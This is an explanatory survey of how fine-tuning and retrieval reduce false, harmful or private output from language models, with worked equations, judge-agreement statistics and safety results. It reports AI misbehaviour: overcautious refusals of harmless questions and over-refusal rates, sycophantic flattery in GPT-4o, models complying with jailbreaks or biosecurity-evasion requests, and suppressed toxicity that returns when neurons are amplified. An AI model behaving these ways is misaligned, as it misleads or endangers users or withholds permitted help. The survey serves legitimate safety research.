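# Fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation as ways to prevent undesirable output from language models

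## What counts as undesirable output, and where the two methods act

Developers use fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to keep language models from producing undesirable output, such as false statements, other people's private details or instructions for crimes. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples, preferences or graded answers. RAG leaves the model unchanged. It fetches passages from an outside collection of texts, called the document store, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The two methods are easy to confuse because either can turn a bad answer into a good one, but fine-tuning acts during training, while RAG acts when the model is used.

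### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this loop with the simplest rule, which always takes the most probable token. Many systems instead draw the token at random according to the probabilities, so, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) points out, the same input may not produce the same output.

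The probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets and that stay fixed while it answers. The context is all the text the model has before it at that moment: the operator's instructions, the user's question, any documents, and the part of the answer already written. In the notation of *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026), the probability of the token at position *t* is $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, where θ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens that come before. The probability of a whole text is the product of these terms:

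$$p_\theta(y_{0:T}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning changes θ. Retrieval changes $y_{<t}$.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a pharmacy's website for the maximum daily dose of pelmirol, an invented drug. The regulator lowered the limit from 40 mg to 30 mg last month, after the model was trained, so its training texts all give the old figure. After "The maximum daily dose is", the model might assign a probability of 0.80 to "40" and 0.05 to "30" (the numbers are made up). The pharmacy's developer could fine-tune the model on examples with the new limit, changing its weights until "30" is more probable than "40". Or the developer could have the system fetch the current leaflet. With "30 mg" in the context, the model might assign a probability of 0.90 to "30" without any change to its weights.

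The fine-tuned change applies to every later question until someone trains the model again. The leaflet affects only the answer for which the system fetched it, but when the limit next changes, the pharmacy only has to replace the leaflet. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists up-to-date answers with little training among retrieval's main benefits. With either method, the old figure will usually keep some probability. If "40" still has a probability of 0.05 and the software draws tokens at random, about one customer in twenty will read the wrong dose, so a single correct answer in a test is weak evidence that the error is fixed.

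### False, harmful, private

Two more people write to the pharmacy's assistant, one asking how to forge a prescription and the other asking which prescriptions a neighbour has collected this year. A bad answer to either question would be undesirable for a different reason than the outdated dose.

The outdated dose is a hallucination, the term researchers use when a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. Instructions for forging a prescription count as harmful output because the rules of the developer or the pharmacy forbid giving them to anyone. The neighbour's prescriptions are accurate, and the assistant may read them out to the neighbour, but this reader is not entitled to them. Ni and colleagues draw similar distinctions. They take six requirements for trustworthy systems from the US standards agency NIST, which lists reliability, safety and privacy separately. Their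 example for privacy is a healthcare assistant that retrieves medical records.

An accurate answer can be forbidden or private, and a false one can break no rule at all:

| The assistant's answer | True? | Permitted? | Is this reader entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40 mg a day" | No | Yes | Yes |
| The wrong year for the pharmacy's founding | No | Yes | Yes |
| A forging method that works | Yes | No | No reader is |
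| A forging method that does not work | No | No | No reader is |
| The neighbour's real prescriptions | Yes | Yes, to the neighbour | No |

Here, as in most safety tests, "harmful" describes content that a written policy forbids, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The false answer "40 mg" could injure a patient, unlike the wrong founding year, but neither answer breaks a rule about what the assistant may discuss. A model that repeatedly gives dangerous doses can therefore pass a test of this kind.

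Measurements show a gap between accuracy and harm. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five openly available models and scored every answer twice, once for whether it conveyed the content of a reference answer taken from Wikipedia and once for whether automated safety judges flagged it. Accurate answers to such questions are dangerous because a criminal could use them. The models gave accurate answers more often than the judges flagged harmful ones. Some of that gap arose because the judges missed harmful answers. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser read the accurate but unflagged answers, they found many that probably deserved a flag, typically about historical events and nonviolent crimes. In others, the model had supplied the techniques under a notice that they were for educational purposes only.

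False content can also count as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of safety judges, human labellers marked malicious code as harmful even if it would not have run, because they were scoring whether the model had complied.

The line between "permitted" and "entitled" is less clear, because permission also depends somewhat on the reader. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that what is dangerous to tell a schoolchild differs from what is dangerous to tell a trained intelligence officer. In practice, permission and entitlement still require different evidence. A policy document and the text of the answer are usually enough to decide whether the assistant may explain forgery, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether the person typing is the neighbour.

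### How researchers judge an answer

The oldest way to judge output is to have people read it, but people disagree about what is harmful. For the test set of the safety classifier *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 1,725 pairs of request and answer. Their agreement, measured as kappa, was 0.72 on whether the model had refused but only 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful.

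Kappa corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by luck, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction for chance matters because most answers in a safety test are usually safe. Two judges that each flag 15% of answers at random will agree on about 75% of them, almost always on "safe", but their kappa will be about 0.

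Human reading is slow and expensive, so most experiments use automated judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) divides these into general language models given grading instructions and specialised guardrail models. Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues built at Meta (*Llama Guard*, 2023), is a guardrail model made by fine-tuning a language model. Its context contains a written policy with numbered categories, followed by the conversation. Its first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates. The probability of that first token serves as a score. Meta's in-house testers labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses, and the team trained the model on three quarters of them. A user can replace the policy without retraining by changing the context. The original policy covers violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled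 substances, self-harm and criminal planning, but not false statements or private data.

WildGuard labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Its risk categories include privacy and misinformation, so a single "harmful" label can cover any of the three faults that the pharmacy would want to tell apart.

In a study of how retrieved documents affect harmful output, Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran both classifiers and Google's ShieldGemma on 6,920 answers. Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, compared with 0.47 and 0.48 for their pairings with ShieldGemma. Overall, Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%, but the differences were much larger on some topics. On fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of answers, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%, probably because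 none of the four policies ShieldGemma checks (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material) is about fraud. A pharmacy that relied on ShieldGemma to catch advice on forged prescriptions might see no flagged answers even if its model was giving such advice. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of the three classifiers flagged it, and they found that the broad trends across models and conditions held whichever classifier they used.

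Papers that report only raw agreement can make judges look more consistent than they are. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main one on 85% to 91% of 467 answers to harmful questions. If each judge flagged 15% of answers, kappa would be roughly 0.4 to 0.65, about the same as in RAG-Safety-Bench. Averages again varied less than single labels, and swapping the judge changed the paper's headline rate of harmful compliance by at most 0.65 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that compare two methods over hundreds of questions, but much less so for a filter that has to decide about one answer.

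Agreement also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six general language models the same answers to grade and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. On whether an English answer was safe, alpha was 0.60 for questions about violence and other overt harms. It was −0.04 for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, although the judges' raw labels matched 74% of the time. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the advice unsafe, with the reasoning that a language model should not give it. The judges were in effect applying different policies, so reading the answers more carefully would not resolve that kind of disagreement. A question about a maximum dose is more like regulated advice than violence. RAG-Safety-Bench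 leaves out medical advice and privacy, so its figures apply to the forged prescription but hardly at all to the pharmacy's other two requests.

Deliberate attacks on a model make its output even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers that one automated judge had already flagged, and found that the judges' accuracy often fell to near chance.

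Truth is easier to grade if the grader has the right answer. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Opus 4.7 compare answers with the reference text, its verdicts agreed with those of two human annotators at a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92 on a sample of 100. But the reference has to be current, because a judge using last month's pelmirol leaflet would mark "40 mg" as correct.

### Other safeguards

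The classifiers that grade answers in experiments can also block them in products. In tests by Rao and colleagues, using WildGuard as a filter between users and a model cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, from 79.8% to 2.4%. Such filters inspect the request or the finished answer and change neither the weights nor the context. A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, does enter the context, but it is the same for every question and is not retrieved from a document store. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that this protection fails if the model later gets the missing knowledge through its context or fine-tuning. Access controls limit who may use a model and what it can reach, and a login check may protect the neighbour's prescriptions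 better than any change to the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) adds monitoring and pre-release tests to these measures, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment. Developers generally combine several of these measures, so a product's safety record seldom shows what fine-tuning or retrieval contributed on its own.

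## Fine-tuning: how training makes an output less likely

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. That collection includes burglary tips and outdated drug doses, so the pretrained model gives some probability to both. Fine-tuning uses much less data to shift probability from such outputs to others. Developers usually fine-tune in stages, starting with example answers and then using people's choices between answers. For many recent models, they also use another model's grades of answers, based on a written policy.

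### Example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write the answers that the developer wants, and training makes those answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ covers only the earlier tokens of the answer, because the prompt has its own symbol. Each token of the desired answer adds a term to the loss that is large if the model gives the token a low probability and close to zero if the probability is close to 1. The pharmacy's assistant gave "30" a probability of 0.05 after "The maximum daily dose is", so that token adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Once training has raised the probability to 0.90, it adds about 0.1. To lower the loss, the training software calculates how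 a small change in each weight would affect it, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this with the next batch of examples.

The formula doesn't include any bad answers. "40" becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of "30" lowers the combined probability of the others. Fine-tuning makes harmful output less likely in the same way. If the examples pair requests for forged prescriptions with replies that begin "I'm sorry", that opening becomes more likely, and whatever the model would otherwise have written becomes less likely. How far the effect spreads to requests outside the training set depends on how closely the model's internal processing of them resembles its processing of the training requests, and developers can find that out only by testing.

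### Choices between answers

Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is usually a language model with a changed final layer, so that it outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and a complete answer. The usual assumption, which comes from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

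$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people made as probable as possible. If a refusal scores 0 and a set of forging instructions scores −3, the formula predicts that people will pick the refusal about 95% of the time, and adding 10 to both scores would not change that prediction.

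A reward model can be no better than the labellers' choices it is trained on. Those labellers probably disagree about harm much as WildGuard's annotators did. If they tend to prefer a confident answer with the wrong dose to a hesitant answer with the right one, the reward model will tend to give the wrong answer a higher score.

### Reward minus divergence

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this stage directly lowers the probability of unsafe replies that the model produces.

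Maximising the score alone works badly, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. With enough training, the language model drifts towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was at the start of this stage, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

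The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes a difference between them.

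This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$. The first part does not depend on θ, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$. So the best new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

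Suppose the model has just two possible replies to a request for forging instructions. It writes the unsafe one with probability 0.20 and the safe one with probability 0.80. The unsafe reply has a reward of −3, the safe reply has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The unsafe reply's share becomes 0.20 × e⁻³, or about 0.010, while the safe reply keeps 0.80. Dividing by their sum, 0.810, gives

$$p^*(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{0.20 \, e^{-3}}{0.20 \, e^{-3} + 0.80} \approx 0.012$$

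Training cuts the unsafe reply from 20% to about 1.2%. It may seem odd that the optimum is not zero, since nobody wants the unsafe reply, but the penalty makes the last percentage point too expensive:

| Probability of the unsafe reply | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | −0.600 | 0 | −0.600 |
| 1.2% | −0.037 | 0.174 | −0.211 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.223 | −0.223 |

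A lower β or a more negative reward makes the unsafe reply less likely. Its probability falls to 0.06% with β at 0.5, but only to 5.3% with β at 2. Lowering it to one in a million with β at 1 would take a reward of about −12.4. But $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for every finite reward, so any reply the original model could write keeps some probability. The remaining probability matters most when someone can ask repeatedly. At 1.2% per attempt, a person who asks 100 times has about a 71% chance of getting the forging instructions at least once.

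The formula multiplies the old probabilities, which also helps explain why developers usually train a model on example answers before using reinforcement learning. If the original model refuses one time in 100,000, it will hardly ever produce a refusal that reinforcement learning can reward. Training it first on a few hundred written refusals makes it refuse often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

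Real training only approximates this solution. A model has far too many possible replies for anyone to compute $Z(x)$, and training stops long before an exact optimum. The formula also describes each prompt separately, but training covers only a sample of prompts, so the unsafe reply may keep a probability much higher than 1.2% when a request is worded unlike any of them. The calculation also describes only how often a reply appears, not whether the ability to write it remains in the weights.

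The reward does not have to come from human choices. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because of its sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. For the next model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The two models differ in other ways, so the reward may not account for all of the reduction.

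### Preferences without a reward model

Reinforcement learning is awkward to run. Developers have to train a reward model, keep a copy of the original model for the penalty, and generate fresh replies throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the closed-form solution offers a shortcut. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

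The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. When two replies to the same prompt are compared, it appears in both scores and cancels. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula therefore leaves a loss that contains only the two models' probabilities for the preferred reply $y_w$ and the rejected reply $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

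The forging example confirms this. The probability of the safe reply rose from 0.80 to 0.988, a log ratio of 0.21, and that of the unsafe reply fell from 0.20 to 0.012, a log ratio of −2.79. The difference between the log ratios is 3, which equals the gap between the two rewards. A developer can therefore train the model directly on a file of paired answers, using software much like that for supervised fine-tuning.

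Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum as the penalised objective if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the pairs cover the replies that matter. In practice, the pairs' coverage is limited. The standard version doesn't generate new replies during training, so training can't reveal bad answers that are missing from the pairs. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities. Training can therefore make both replies less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster, and the freed probability goes to replies that no one has compared.

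### Training against written rules

Thousands of human choices imply a policy that nobody has written down, so a file of those choices would do little to help the pharmacy understand why its assistant refuses one question about sleeping pills and answers another. Two methods start from a written text instead.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic began with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer according to a principle from a short list and to revise it. After several rounds of this, they fine-tuned a model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to one of the principles, and its choices replaced human labels on harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices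 about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

The mathematics is the same as before, and only the source of the answers and labels differs. The method relies on models being better at recognising a bad answer than at avoiding one. If the model misreads a principle when it grades answers, training will spread the misreading. Anthropic still trains in this spirit. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", which is much longer than the original list.

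Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), teaches the policy text to the model itself. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The training has these steps:

1. The developers put the relevant part of the safety policy in the context, along with a user's request, and have a reasoning model work through the policy before answering.
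2. A second model that also has the policy grades the results, and the developers keep only the good ones.
3. They remove the policy from the context and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. In reinforcement learning, the grading model scores new answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning behind them.

The third step matters most. Because the training examples contain reasoning about the policy but not the policy itself, the model has to learn to recall the rules from its weights. When a user asks about forging a prescription, the model can reason that the rules forbid instructions for fraud but allow an explanation of how pharmacists detect it. A model trained only on refusals lacks this intermediate reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still credits reasoning with helping the company's reasoning models follow specific guidelines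 and resist attempts to bypass safety rules.

Learning the rules this way has the same drawback as learning the pelmirol limit from examples: any change means more training.

### The first experiments

Early work suggested that fine-tuning could change a model's answers with little data. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, wrote 80 short question-and-answer texts that reflected chosen positions on sensitive topics and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on them. They reported that human raters found the resulting answers closer to those positions than answers from the original models or from models fine-tuned on neutral text, and that a toxicity classifier gave them lower scores. The effect grew with the size of the model. Because 80 texts cannot teach a model much about the world, the fine-tuning probably made GPT-3 more likely to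 give answers it could already write.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which combined the stages on a larger scale. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's replies. OpenAI used the answers for supervised fine-tuning, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then trained the model further by reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

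The results on harm were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. But when the researchers, who had trained it to follow instructions, asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

### A few hundred safety examples

By 2023 anyone could download an open model and train it to follow instructions, often with data that contained hardly any refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of such training and tested whether adding safety examples helped. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and a Falcon model with 7 billion, on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They then repeated the training with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples mixed in.

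For the safety examples, the researchers drew 2,000 questions from a set that Anthropic's testers had written to provoke harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo turn each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The same model wrote the answers, mostly refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The training took little compute because they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices alongside some of them. In the smaller LLaMA, these matrices contain about 2 million weights, compared with nearly 7 billion in the original model.

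When trained without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers read. A classifier rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4, and its scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The same pattern appeared in results from OpenAI's moderation tool and in a comparison in which two of the researchers chose between answers without knowing which model had written them. The other two models behaved similarly.

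The added examples did not make the model noticeably less capable. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it went from 79.7% to 79.3%. In tests of general instruction-following, an automated judge chose the safety-tuned model's answers about as often as the original's.

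Bianchi and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of them. The researchers suspected that the data had too few harmless requests with alarming words in them. If nearly every example containing "kill" or "shoot" ends in a refusal, the model could lower its training loss by refusing whenever such a word appears. More safety data of the same kind would strengthen this tendency, whereas examples that answer questions about killing weeds would weaken it.

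The form of the examples also mattered. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions. "How do I break into a house?" and "Write a guide to breaking into a house" are requests for the same information, so fine-tuning generalised less than a reader would expect. The researchers also found a related gap between opinions and behaviour. Even the model trained without safety data usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim when instructed to. Constitutional AI exploits this gap by using a model's ability to recognise harmful text to change what it writes.

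A model will also copy the style of its examples, including its flaws. Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7b-chat, an open model trained partly on conversations that Anthropic had collected for training reward models. In those conversations, the assistant often dodged harmful questions by pretending not to understand them. MPT-7b-chat refused many malicious instructions, but it often replied that it was not sure what the user was asking. Its average harm score was 1.65, compared with 1.22 for a LLaMA model whose fine-tuning data included 500 purpose-made examples.

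The harm classifier had a similar problem, rating answers to ordinary requests as harmful after the researchers trained it only on conversations designed to provoke harm. Adding 2,000 harmless conversations to its training data fixed this without changing the trends.

The finding that a few hundred examples have a large effect has held up well for direct requests to small models. It is much weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the study did not test jailbreaks and the researchers expected experts to get around the training. They also generated answers at settings that strongly favour the most probable text, so a reply whose probability had fallen to 1% would seldom have appeared in their results.

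### Rates in current models

Anthropic tests its models with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports the share of responses that do not help with the harm. The unsafe-response rate is the share that remains. Anthropic published the following results in September 2026. "Consumer app" means the model with the system prompt Anthropic uses in its own product. Anthropic ran the tests without the other safeguards it uses in production. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model declined.

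| Model | Unsafe, no system prompt | Unsafe, consumer app | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

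Bianchi's LLaMA gave unsafe responses 88% of the time when trained without safety data, and was overcautious on more than half of the trick questions when trained with the most safety data. The test sets are too different for a strict comparison, but the trade-off between unsafe responses and overcaution is clearly much milder now.

The table also shows that much of a product's safety can come from outside the weights. Fable 5.1 has the same weights in both columns, yet its unsafe-response rate is 11 times lower in the consumer app. Without a system prompt it has the worst rate of the five models, and in the app it nearly matches the best. A company that builds on the bare model and writes no safety instructions should expect a rate closer to the one in the first column. OpenAI drew a different lesson from its trouble with sycophancy, and its GPT-5 card described system prompts as easy to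 modify but weaker in effect than changes in post-training. Both can be true, since a prompt may be good at getting a model to follow rules it has already learned but poor at changing its general style.

Strict grading accounts for part of the 5.33%. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counted such answers as failures because of the procedural detail, though many discouraged drug use and a public health worker might well prefer them to a refusal.

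Single requests are also an easier test than long conversations. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without a system prompt and in 94% with the app's instructions. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. These rates describe the previous version, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9. The training recipe seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz reviewed the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences in the section on training.

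OpenAI's figures are harder to turn into a general rate. By August 2025 its models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so the company wrote a harder set. The version it used to test GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 concentrates on conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category.

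The same difficulty affects jailbreak tests. In 2025, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers to between 0.1% and 0.5% of requests that used known jailbreak techniques, depending on the category. The faster gpt-5-main did so for 2.2% to 6.6%. A year later, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. The attacks had changed since 2025, so Astra's 8.5% failure rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.5%. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI now has attacker models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. This lowers the older models' scores by design, so the comparison with Sol probably overstates Astra's improvement somewhat. OpenAI partly corrects for this by taking half of the prompts in that set from an attacker it did not use in training.

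OpenAI's newest models, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), show that such gains can be lost. After the models became less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, but *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

An outside test found a related failure before release. In late October, SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. One had OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, so SecureBio could test the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that this variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated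 variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the fault.

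## Removal and suppression: what fine-tuning leaves in the model

A refusal does not show whether a model could have answered. Safety training might have removed the ability from the weights, or it might have suppressed the output, making it unlikely while leaving the ability in place. A model that can no longer explain how to forge a prescription would get the same score on a set of direct requests as one that can but nearly always refuses.

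Researchers distinguish removal from suppression by changing something other than the request. They train the model a little further on other material, put it in a situation that its safety training did not cover, or write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. If the behaviour comes back quickly, the ability was still in the model. Speed matters because enough new training could teach a model almost anything. If the behaviour does not come back, that is weaker evidence of removal, since it might return under an untried test.

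People often argue that a model is safe because it refuses requests in a safety test. This follows only if the test resembles real use and the refusals last through any changes developers later make to the model. Both conditions would matter less if fine-tuning had removed the ability instead of suppressing it, because a model cannot give instructions that it does not have and cannot work out.

### Toxic language in GPT-2

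In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside GPT2-medium for the ability to produce toxic language. This early OpenAI model is small enough to examine closely, and a classifier can score toxic language.

As a model processes text, it builds up an internal state, a list of numbers that each layer adds to and that finally determines the probabilities for the next token. Much of what a layer adds comes from units called neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value $v_i$, which is what it adds. If $x$ is the internal state, the neurons of one layer together add

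$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

The function $g$ is close to zero unless $x$ points in roughly the same direction as the key. To find neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state. They then picked the 128 neurons whose values were closest in direction to the classifier's toxic direction.

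Next they used direct preference optimisation to train the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed. Each part of the model, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training, where 1 means exactly the same direction. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the internal state, which then matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely, so those neurons responded less.

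Lee and colleagues checked this explanation by making the keys of seven toxic neurons ten times larger. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started. Since the model had not been taught toxic language again, the fine-tuning must have bypassed the ability without deleting it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-wrote, corrected part of this account. It took four models that had not yet been trained to reduce toxicity and set the activity of chosen neurons to the level it had after that training. In GPT2-medium, changing the 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the drop in toxicity from training. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 8 billion weights, it accounted for between 2.5% and 16.5%. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved away from toxicity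 and the rest moved towards it. The finding changes the account of where suppression occurs, but it doesn't suggest removal, because the neurons' values before and after training again had a similarity of 0.99.

Others have tried to change the model's internal states through training. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, trained a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless continuations by the model's internal state at each token. They also trained the language model to make that classifier fail, while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model. If the internal states for the two kinds of text become the same, the next-token probabilities must be the same too. On the smallest GPT-2, the toxicity score was 0.096 after this training, compared with 0.151 after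 direct preference optimisation.

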